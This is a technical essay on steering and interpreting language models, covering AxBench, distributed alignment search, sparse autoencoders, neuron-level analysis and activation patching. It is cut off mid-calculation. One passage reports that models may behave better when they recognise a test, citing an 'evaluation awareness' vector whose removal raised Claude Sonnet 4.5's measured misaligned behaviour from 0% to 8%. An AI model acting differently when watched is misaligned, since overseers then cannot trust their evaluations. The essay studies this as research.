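Suppose the agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem is a person who steers a language model. The environment is the network and its prompts, the decision is the choice of intervention, and the payoff is the wanted behaviour minus the side effects. If this person chose nearly the best intervention under every possible shift, without further testing, their choices would contain a causal model of everything that affects the payoff. Even a long list of memorised tricks would contain the same information as that model if it covered every shift.

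The causal model has to cover the variables that the shifts act on, so the person doesn't necessarily need to know about attention heads or features. If only the prompts change, the person has to know how a prompt's topic, language and wording alter the effect of the intervention, all of which they could learn from inputs and outputs. The causal model needs internal variables when a shift acts directly on the network's internals, for example because someone trains the network further or adds a second steering vector.

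The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot practise after a shift. An operator who can rerun the tests whenever something changes may need only effect knowledge indefinitely. Real operators also don't have to handle every conceivable change to every variable, and Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts requires correspondingly less causal knowledge. Their theorem therefore supports moving from effect knowledge to route knowledge as the range of untested changes grows, but it gives little support for requiring knowledge of the whole mechanism.

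### How well simple methods work

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning with methods that change activations. It tested two layers in each of two 2024 models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts per layer drawn from descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, another language model helped produce 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept.

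To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and let it write up to 128 tokens for each. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, addressing the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. For methods with an adjustable strength, they used five of the instructions to choose among 14 strengths and the other five to compute the score. They also measured how well most methods could detect each concept in a text.

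| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning that edits activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts, 2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that adds small weight changes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
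| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest on average, with a much larger lead in the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07 against 0.63 and 0.40 for ReFT-r1 at the two layers. The table also shows, at a larger scale than the previous section's experiments, that a method can predict well but steer poorly. The probe detected concepts about as well as the mean difference but steered less than half as well. Choosing SAE features by their detection scores made them far better at detecting concepts but slightly worse at steering.

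ReFT-r1's training adjusts the direction to make the desired text more likely, so it takes the later layers into account. That may be why it did much better than the mean difference. But another method that trained a steering vector through the model scored only 0.026, the lowest of all, so this kind of training is not enough by itself.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later reported in *Steering LLMs?* that SAE features come close to LoRA's score on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. Much of the original shortfall therefore seems to come from selecting the wrong features or labelling them badly, as Wu and colleagues had suspected in part. Judging by the original scores, SAEs are still some way behind prompting.

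AxBench is good evidence that an operator can make a model talk about a given subject without route knowledge. It is not evidence that effect knowledge is unnecessary, since Wu and colleagues used trial and error to set the strength of the methods where it was adjustable. The benchmark also provides little evidence about more demanding tasks, because all the instructions came from one general collection, nobody tried to undo the steering, and the scores do not measure what else changed in the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues list users who circumvent prompts and fine-tuning as a reason to look for other kinds of control.

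A second line of work learns concept vectors from labelled prompts with a more flexible predictor than a linear probe. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2026, uses a recursive feature machine for this. The method fits a function f that predicts the label from the activation h, and then computes

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ,

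which averages the outer product of the function's slope with itself over the n training examples. Directions that strongly affect the prediction get a large weight in M. The method rescales the activations with the square root of M, which stretches those directions and shrinks the rest, and fits f again. After several rounds, the leading eigenvector of M serves as the concept vector for both detection and steering. In *Science*'s year of publication the method had already become a regular alternative to mean differences and probes, and *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) includes all three.

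The slopes in M are those of the predictor f, not the language model. If f were linear, its slope would be the same everywhere and M would return the weights of an ordinary regularised probe. A nonlinear f can fit more complicated patterns, but like a probe it leaves out the later layers, so users have to try the vector to find out whether it steers the model. When it works, they have learned its effect with little effort, but not how the vector produces it.

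### The dispute over proxy tasks

Results like these have changed some researchers' goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away in 2025 from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real goal. It recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing, and designing more complex ones only when these have failed.

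Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point to probes built on SAE features, which have failed when the data changed because the training data had not determined which features would carry over. They do not see this as a reason to abandon SAEs, since better evaluation could address it.

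This condition is correct, but an operator can often meet it without looking inside the model. In the box example, if the proxy contains only prompts that end in "Box A's color is", the operator cannot tell a change in the assigned colour from a general preference for the word "green". Adding the question about grass can separate the two, and the operator only needs to read the model's answer. Joshi and colleagues themselves count proxy performance and stress tests among the relevant evidence. A causal account has to pass a similar check, because its guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold in use.

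Behavioural tests are not enough when the operator cannot test for the real goal. For example, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the pragmatic position, reports that subtracting an "evaluation awareness" vector from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%. The review calls the higher figure more believable and treats the result as a success for simple methods.

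But the meaning of the 8% figure depends on how subtracting the vector changed the model's behaviour. If it only removed the model's recognition of the test, 8% estimates how the model would behave outside tests. If it also weakened the model's tendency to refuse, for instance, the edit itself may have caused some of the bad behaviour. Subtracting other vectors of the same length would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but it would not rule out that this vector specifically weakens refusal. The review's main criticism is that researchers using the pragmatic framework have no way to notice when a proxy has stopped tracking the real goal. In cases like this one, knowing how the edit changes behaviour would help them notice.

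The pragmatists have the better case on where to begin and what should count as progress, but Joshi and colleagues are right about when a result can justify claims beyond the tests. The disagreement matters most for behaviour that nobody can observe before it has real consequences.

### How much causal knowledge a task needs

Higher stakes require more testing, but they don't automatically require a causal account. If an operator runs n independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that steering fails less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is often feasible, while showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts in use, and if they don't, running more of the same tests won't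 correct the estimate.

A task is also harder when its effect must be narrow. An operator who wants a more cheerful tone can tolerate small changes elsewhere, but one who wants to alter a single fact cannot. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding the whole subspace that carries a concept, while editing knowledge requires separating the individual variables within it. But knowing where a model stores a fact has not reliably shown where to edit it, so an operator still has to measure the edit's effect.

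These considerations lead to the following rule.

| Features of the task | Knowledge to aim for | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are cheap and easy to see, and test prompts resemble those in use | Effect knowledge | Try prompting, fine-tuning and steering, and keep what works best. |
| Failures are costly, but the operator can test realistic prompts in large numbers and retest after every change | Effect knowledge, from many more tests | Set the tolerable failure rate first and work out the number of tests from it. |
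| The effect must be narrow | Effect knowledge that includes side effects, and route knowledge if nobody can list the side effects that matter | Test related and unrelated behaviour, then trace what else the edit changes. |
| The prompts or the weights will change and retesting is impossible | Route knowledge | Find out which changes would break the route, and test those in advance. |
| The model may behave differently when tested | Route knowledge | Check that the intervention changes the intended variable and not the behaviour directly. |
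| A single failure would be catastrophic and nobody can list the changes that might cause it | Mechanism knowledge | Do not let safety depend on steering alone. |

If a task fits several rows, the most demanding one applies. An operator who cannot get the knowledge a row requires can sometimes change the task instead, by limiting the model to prompts like the tested ones or by freezing its weights.

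For tasks in the last row, an operator's only option currently is to restrict what the model can do and add safeguards that would still work if the steering failed, because nobody knows the mechanisms of a large language model. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what these systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy far more capable ones.

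## Choosing the variables to intervene on

To change a model's answer to the box prompt, an operator first has to decide what to treat as one variable. Replacing the whole activation at the final position changes all the information held there, including which box the question is about and that a colour should come next. Replacing the value of a single neuron may have no noticeable effect. Most researchers choose something between these extremes, and there are four main candidates.

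| Candidate | Cost | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Nothing to train, and few enough to test one by one | A head does one job on the prompts in question | One head carries two variables, so an intervention changes both |
| MLP neuron | Nothing to train, but hundreds of thousands to search | The effects of single neurons, or small sets of them, are meaningful | The variable is spread over many neurons, or one neuron serves several purposes |
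| SAE feature | A second network for each layer, unless a public one exists | Activations are sums of a few reusable features | The dictionary merges or splits concepts and leaves part of the activation unexplained |
| Subspace trained on swaps between runs | Paired prompts, a hypothesis about the variable, and a training run for each layer and position | The variable occupies a flat subspace of the activation space | The search finds a direction that works when swapped but that the model does not normally use |

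Directions from probes and mean differences are cheaper than trained subspaces, but nobody consults the later layers when computing them.

### Swapping a variable between two runs

Whether a candidate is a good variable depends on what it is supposed to represent. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, is a framework for testing whether it represents that. A researcher proposes a simple causal model, called the high-level model, of how the network might produce its answer, and matches each variable in the model to a part of the network. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if changing any of its variables has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network.

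A plausible high-level model for the box prompt has two steps. The first step works out which box the question is about and stores a pointer, "first" or "second". The second step looks up the colour of that box and stores it as the answer. If part of the activation at the final position affects the answer, it could hold either the pointer or the colour, and an interchange intervention can show which.

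1. Run the model on a base prompt, "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is".
2. Run it on a source prompt, "Box A is red. Box B is yellow. Box B's color is", and record the candidate's value.
3. Run the base prompt again with the candidate set to the recorded value.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model and compare the two answers.

In the source run, the pointer is "second" and the colour is "yellow". The possible results are therefore easy to tell apart.

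| What the candidate holds | Answer to the base prompt after the swap |
|---|---|
| The pointer | "Green", the colour of the second box in the base prompt |
| The colour | "Yellow" |
| Nothing that later layers use here | "Blue", as before |

The swap is activation patching restricted to the candidate. The high-level model adds a prediction that the experiment can falsify, as long as the researcher chooses a source prompt for which the two hypotheses predict different outputs. If the source were "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box B's color is", both hypotheses would predict "green", and the experiment could not distinguish them.

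Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of prompts and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the network and the high-level model agree. For N pairs of a base b and a source c,

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[H(b; X ← X(c)) = M(b; Π ← Π(c))],

where H is the high-level model, X its variable, M the network and Π the candidate. The bracket counts 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they differ.

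A high IIA does not single out one high-level model, because any other model that makes the same predictions for these pairs would score equally well. A low IIA is also ambiguous, since either the candidate or the high-level model may be wrong. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) faced this second ambiguity in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, when they looked for the "carry the one" step in addition. If a model uses this step, swapping the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change its answer from 42 to 32. The results were at chance for Gemma 2 2B and only slightly encouraging for Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that their methods could not find.

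### Training a subspace to behave like a variable

Distributed alignment search (DAS), also from Geiger and colleagues, finds a candidate by training it directly on interchange interventions. It works as follows.

1. **Setup.** The researcher picks a variable from the high-level model, a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k. For each pair of prompts, the high-level model supplies the answer y* that the network should give after the swap.
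2. **Rotation.** DAS starts with k random perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix R. This amounts to rotating the activation space so that its first k axes hold the candidate and the remaining axes hold everything else.
3. **Swap.** The base activation takes on the source's values along the k directions and keeps its own values along all the others: h_new = h_b + RRᵀ(h_c − h_b).
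4. **Training.** The later layers run on h_new, and gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss −log P(y* | do(h = h_new)). The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. **Held-out test.** The researcher freezes R and measures the IIA on new pairs, ideally with new wording. A random subspace of the same size shows how often a swap succeeds without any training.

In the earlier example of an activation with two numbers, the later layers add the numbers, so the direction that matters is (1, 1). Suppose the base activation is (1, 2) and the source activation is (4, 0). Swapping along (1, 1) gives (1.5, 2.5). The sum is now 4, as in the source, while the difference is still −1, as in the base. Neither the probe nor the mean difference pointed along (1, 1), but DAS can find this direction because its loss depends on what the later layers do.

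A single search with DAS takes little compute. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, trained each subspace for about 150 steps with 16 examples per step, or about 2,400 swaps. But DAS has to search each layer and position separately, so covering 15 positions in 32 layers would take 480 searches and about 1.15 million swaps for one variable, each with a backward pass.

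### How the candidates compare

The causal-variable track of the benchmark compares these methods on five tasks. One variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, which works like the pointer in the box example. Others are the country, continent and language of a city. In half of the city prompts, the question is about a different attribute from the one the researchers swap, so the model's answer should stay the same. Interventions therefore score better if they change one attribute without affecting related ones.

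Most of the tests use the residual stream. The benchmark compares DAS with swapping selected coordinates, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or SAE features of the activation. Mueller and colleagues call the coordinates "neurons", but they are individual numbers in the residual stream, not units inside an MLP. For these three methods, a training procedure used the high-level model to select what to swap. The scores below are IIA percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

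| What the researchers swapped | Position of the right answer | Continent | Country | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Selected coordinates | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

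DAS had the best average over layers in 19 of 20 comparisons across all models and tasks. The exception was the carried-one variable in Gemma, where every method was near chance. Mueller and colleagues do not find DAS's lead surprising, because only DAS uses the high-level model to learn its features.

The poor result for SAEs is more informative. Their features scored lower than plain coordinates in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 14 points when averaged over layers. On AxBench, much of the SAEs' shortfall seemed to come from choosing or labelling features badly. That explanation fits less well here, because the selection was supervised. But the result depends on the public SAEs the benchmark used, which were for models from 2024, and better SAEs could score higher.

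Some variables are also easier to control than the averages suggest. When the variable was the answer itself, swapping the whole activation in the best layer gave an IIA of 99% or 100% in every model. An operator who only wants to replace the answer may not need a finer variable. Finer variables matter when something else at the same place has to stay the same.

The benchmark also tests whole attention heads in GPT-2. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", four heads carry both the repeated name and its position, and make the model less likely to repeat "John". When whole heads were assigned to the two variables, the mean squared error in predicting the effects of swaps was 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. Using DAS subspaces within the heads reduced these errors to 2.20 and 2.08. Whole heads are a workable first approximation here, but they mix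 the two variables.

A shared task later in 2025 invited other researchers to beat these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the causal-variable track, with two extensions of DAS. One added a small neural network to the search during training, and the other added only a simple nonlinear function. Both improved on DAS by 8 to 12 points for city attributes in Llama, but by at most 4 points on multiple-choice questions. The team tried only the simpler version on the carried one, where it did no better than DAS. The two versions scored about the same where both were tested, so the neural network's extra flexibility probably wasn't the main reason for the gains.

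### A case where only a trained subspace worked

Steele and colleagues studied how three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, keep track of facts that hold only in a certain context. In one prompt, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. They wanted to control which colour the models give.

The first attempt to steer Qwen used the mean difference between the two kinds of context, which worked no better than a random direction. It changed the answer in 48% of cases. Twenty random directions of the same length, with their strengths tuned in the same way, changed it in 16% to 58% of cases, and in 40% on average.

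Swapping worked much better, but only if the subspace was trained. In the main run, a swap along the mean difference changed 58% of the held-out answers, the same as a swap along one random direction. Swapping along one trained direction changed 88%, along two 97%, and along four 100%. In Pythia and Falcon3, one trained direction was enough.

The trained subspaces also worked on kinds of context they had not been trained on. A subspace trained on hypothetical statements could control answers about beliefs, paintings and the past. In Qwen, eight-dimensional subspaces changed 81% to 85% of answers when applied to a different kind of context, while random subspaces of the same size changed 28% to 38%. Steele and colleagues conclude that each model has one "router", shared across kinds of context, which selects the context an answer comes from.

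The evidence for control is stronger than the evidence for a router. In Qwen, the swap was at layer 34 of 36, where the activation may already hold the colour that the model is about to name. Swapping a subspace that carries this colour would also work for paintings, beliefs and the past, even if the subspace doesn't select a context. Three dimensions would be enough to tell four colours apart. In Falcon3, the swap came well before the layers that write the colour into the output, which makes this explanation less likely there, though not impossible. Falcon3 also showed the weakest transfer between contexts. A version of the box example in which the source and base prompts use different colours could distinguish the two explanations. Swapping a router should produce the base prompt's other colour, while swapping a colour should produce the source prompt's colour.

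Another experiment shows why the choice of variable has to match the purpose. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen a rule that assigns blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Intervening on a subspace trained to change the colour Qwen reported changed that colour every time, but never changed who received the thing. Intervening on a subspace trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. An operator who had tested only the reported colour would wrongly expect the model's conclusions to change with it. In Falcon3, however, intervening on the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

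### When a successful swap is misleading

DAS scores a direction by whether intervening on it produces the predicted answer, so it can select directions that play no part in how the model normally produces that answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 as an interpretability illusion.

Suppose that the first number is 1 for blue boxes and −1 for red ones, but no later layer uses it. The second number strongly affects the answer, but it is 0 on every prompt. In normal runs, then, neither number passes the colour on, and the model must get it by another route. Swapping along the direction (1, 1) from a red prompt, (−1, 0), into a blue one, (1, 0), gives (0, −1). The difference in the unused first number has changed the second number, so the answer may change too.

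Swapping the whole activation reveals the problem in this example. The result is (−1, 0), and because the second number stays at 0, the answer doesn't change. If swapping a small subspace has a strong effect and swapping the whole activation has almost none, the subspace is probably not part of the model's usual route to the answer. A second check is whether the activation after the subspace swap resembles those from normal runs, and here it does not.

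In 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that the proposed definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss every subspace that contains an unused part, but the example with two numbers shows that a high success rate alone cannot rule out an illusion. An operator might still use such a direction to control the model, but would have no reason to expect it to work on prompts where the second number behaves differently.

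DAS also assumes that a variable occupies a flat subspace, which may be false. Dropping this assumption creates a worse problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map between activations and high-level variables can be any nonlinear function, then under mild conditions almost any network can be aligned with almost any algorithm. In one of their experiments, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% on the task with Mary and John, even though they cannot do the task.

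An unrestricted map can make every swap succeed even if the network never computed a pointer. If every prompt produces a different activation, the map can act as a lookup table that labels each activation with the right pointer and colour. After a swap, the table returns an activation that already leads to the predicted answer.

Flat subspaces may miss variables that the model stores in other ways, but flexible maps may find variables that do not exist. Arad and colleagues therefore ask for more checks on nonlinear methods. One useful check is to repeat the search on a network with random weights, or with a high-level model that is known to be wrong. If the IIA stays high, the original result is weak evidence about the network. Steele and colleagues cite their flat subspace, random controls and transfer to new contexts as evidence that their search did more than fit the training pairs.

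### What unlabelled and paired data can identify

SAEs do not require a high-level model, but their training objective does not determine which features are right. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding a vector for the colour to a vector for the shape, and that all these vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. With two colours and two shapes, at least two dictionaries of four features reproduce every activation exactly.

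- The first has features for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". Each object activates two of them at strength 1, so the total strength is 2.
- The second has features for "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle". Each object activates one of them at strength √2, or about 1.41.

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises either the total strength or the number of active features. The second dictionary, with one feature per combination of colour and shape, has a lower penalty under either measure. Yet it is worse for steering, because removing "red square" removes the shape along with the colour. Which dictionary an SAE learns also depends on the number of features available. With ten colours and ten shapes, the first dictionary needs only 20 features, one for each colour and shape, while the second needs 100, so a small SAE cannot have a feature for every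 combination. Common overall scores for SAEs don't show which dictionary reflects the model's computation, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score similarly to those trained on real models.

Paired prompts provide some of the missing information. Subtracting the activation for a blue square from the activation for a red square cancels the shape and leaves the difference between red and blue. With enough such pairs, a researcher can find the subspace in which activations differ by colour. The pairs do not determine individual axes within this subspace, because any rotation of the axes fits the differences equally well. This does not affect a swap, which replaces all the coordinates in the subspace together.

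The method relies on the pairs differing in only one respect, and on the model's representations of colour and shape adding together. If the model represents a red square as more than the sum of red and square, the difference will also depend on the shape. We also can't tell from the pairs which part of the subspace the later layers use. DAS starts from similar pairs and gets this information by running the later layers.

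Even with the right concepts, features can interfere with each other. If the directions for "red" and "square" have a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 units of "red" also adds 3 units along "square". One remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows when directions overlap. This cannot remove all overlap in an SAE with 65,536 features in a space of 4,096 dimensions, because the space has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions. At least one pair of features must have an absolute cosine of about 0.015 or more. That is a small overlap, but overlaps can add up over many features.

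DAS uses perpendicular directions within each subspace, and a researcher studying several variables can assign each one its own columns of the same rotation. Swapping one variable then leaves the activation's values for the others unchanged at that layer. Later layers can still combine the variables, so the researcher also has to measure whether their effects on the output stay separate.

### The case for neurons

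Neurons would avoid many of these difficulties, because they are already part of the network and need no second model. Researchers largely gave up on them because so many seemed to be polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) still describes polysemanticity as a widespread problem in language models. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

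Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with SAE features were unfair to neurons, because they used the coordinates of an MLP's output, after the MLP had shrunk its longer inner vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the entries of that inner vector, which are the actual neurons. These are better candidates for natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The coordinates of the residual stream lack this property, so the poor results of SAEs against "neurons" in the benchmark don't show how well MLP neurons would do.

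Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They looked for a small set of neurons that could produce this behaviour almost alone, with all other neurons held at their average values. The sets were about 100 times smaller with actual neurons than with the shrunken output. With a better estimate of each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the behaviour, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. This matched the result with SAE features. The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. The prompts follow simple templates, so open-ended behaviour may need far more neurons.

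In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, makes the much broader claim that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons, and that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. His main example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long taken it as evidence of arbitrary mixing, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. He attributes many other mixtures to neurons gradually responding to more things during training. For example, a neuron that responds to "iy" may come to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

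For language models, Cammarata's evidence comes from preliminary audits. In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative activations taken separately) had one main job, 7% had two related jobs and 2% to 4% remained unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model in which he could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in 2023. The difference between these two percentages is not a reliable measure of progress, because the tools changed between the studies and having one main meaning is a looser standard.

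Neel Nanda told reporters that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, especially in combination with other neurons. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes other critics. Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

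The objection about definitions matters because people can often think of a theme that fits the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. A description is more convincing if it predicts how the neuron will respond to new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports that neurons are predictable in this sense. But predicting when a neuron is active only shows what its activity is associated with, and steering depends on how the neuron affects the output.

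Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, come closer to that question by examining what neurons add to the output and by switching them off. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because it is active both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, though, it adds the same thing to the output, the name "John".

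A neuron with a clear meaning can still be the wrong variable for an operator to intervene on. Switching off the "John" neuron to change the answer about the password tool could also affect the answer about the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Neurons are a sensible place to start because defining them takes no extra work, but the operator will often need a set of them, and that set has to pass the same interchange tests as a trained subspace.

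## Designing an intervention and reading its effect

The measured effect of changing a variable, such as the output of one attention head, depends on which prompts the operator compares, what value replaces the activation, and how the operator scores the output. Joshi and colleagues recommend first naming the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. For the box prompt, it might be the average change in how likely the model is to output "blue" rather than "green" when one head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt with the colours swapped.

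### Choosing the second prompt and the site

A patching experiment needs two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is a copy with something changed so that the model answers differently. The experiment can only detect components whose activations differ between the two. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the prompt finds components that handle the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark. Different changes to the box prompt also isolate different components.

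| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What the experiment can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Box A is green. Box B is blue. Box A's color is | green | Which colour goes with which box |
| Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box B's color is | green | Which box the question is about |
| Box A is heavy. Box B is light. Box A's color is | none | Anything that depends on the prompt naming colours |

The colour-swapped prompt in the first row has the same words and the same number of tokens as the clean one, so every position lines up. But a component that only makes colour words more likely has about the same activation on both prompts, so patching it will have almost no effect, however much the model relies on it.

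Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like these for exploring. They recommend confirming a finished hypothesis with a wide range of prompts that vary everything it mentions.

They also suggest starting with a coarse site, the residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to heads and MLP layers, and finally to neurons or features. In the colour-swapped prompt, the difference starts at the two colour words and has to reach the final position to affect the answer. A sweep over the residual stream shows roughly which layers this happens in, so the operator can test the heads in those layers first.

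### Choosing the replacement value

In this table, h is the activation in the current run, h′ is its replacement, x is the clean prompt and x̃ is the corrupted one.

| Intervention | New value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | h′ = 0 | Does the behaviour survive if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | h′ = μ, the average of h over a dataset | Does the behaviour depend on how the component's output varies between prompts? |
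| Resample ablation | h′ = h(xᵣ), where xᵣ is a random prompt | Does the behaviour survive a real value that is unrelated to this prompt? |
| Optimal ablation | h′ = a*, the constant a that minimises the average loss E[L(x; h = a)] | How well can the model do without any information from the component? |
| Patching, corrupted into clean (noising) | h′ = h(x̃), in the run on x | Does the model need the clean activation to keep its answer? |
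| Patching, clean into corrupted (denoising) | h′ = h(x), in the run on x̃ | Is the clean activation enough to restore the answer? |
| Adding a vector | h′ = h + αv | Which way, and how far, does a push along v move the output? |
| Projecting a direction out | h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d)d, where d has length 1 | Does the behaviour depend on where the activation lies along d? |

To see how zero and mean ablation differ, suppose a component adds 9 along some direction if Box A is blue and 11 if it is green. Zero ablation removes the roughly 10 units present on every prompt. If later layers depend on them, the model may fail for reasons unrelated to colour. Mean ablation keeps the 10 units and removes only the difference between the colours.

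Resampling gives either 9 or 11. If Box A is blue and the draw is 11, the ablation removes the information that the box is blue and inserts false information that it is green. If the draw is 9 instead, nothing changes. The average effect over many draws mixes these cases.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on a chosen set of prompts. It is meant to measure only the loss of information. Random resampling can't do less damage on average on those prompts, because the average damage over draws can't be lower than the damage from the best single value. However, the best constant may be a value that the component never produces.

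Resampling has the advantage that each value comes from a real run. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that zeros and means take the model too far from activations that can occur. The choice of replacement value also affects scores for whole circuits, which a later section covers.

An older method avoids writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared it with replacing the tokens with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring layers had a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign of where the model recalls facts.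 The peak almost disappeared when they replaced the tokens instead.

In a second task, adding noise made one head seem to harm the model's performance, although earlier work had found that the head helps by signalling a repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts this head, which is in the first layer and takes the noisy vectors directly as input. They recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise, but they don't claim that results from noise are generally illusory.

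### Choosing the output measure

For the box prompt, the logit difference is the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "green". Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. The logits are close to a linear function of the final residual stream, which is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so a component can add a fixed amount to the logit difference whatever the other components do.

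The same change in a token's logit can change its probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting probability. Raising the logit by 2 takes a probability of 27% to 73%, but takes 99% only to 99.9%. Accuracy is even coarser, because it changes only when the top answer does.

The logit difference can give a false positive, because it also improves when the wrong answer merely becomes less likely. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately can therefore look like a partial success. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logit of each answer separately. They suggest KL divergence for comparing the whole output, although it also measures changes unrelated to the task.

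### Running the patch in both directions

In an invented example, the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 with the colours swapped. The operator saves one head's activations from both runs, then reruns each prompt with the head's activation from the other run. Copying the clean activation into the swapped run gives a logit difference of 1, and copying the swapped activation into the clean run gives 3.2.

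To normalise these results, the operator divides each change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_swapped) / (LD_clean − LD_swapped) = (1 − (−4)) / 8 = 62.5%

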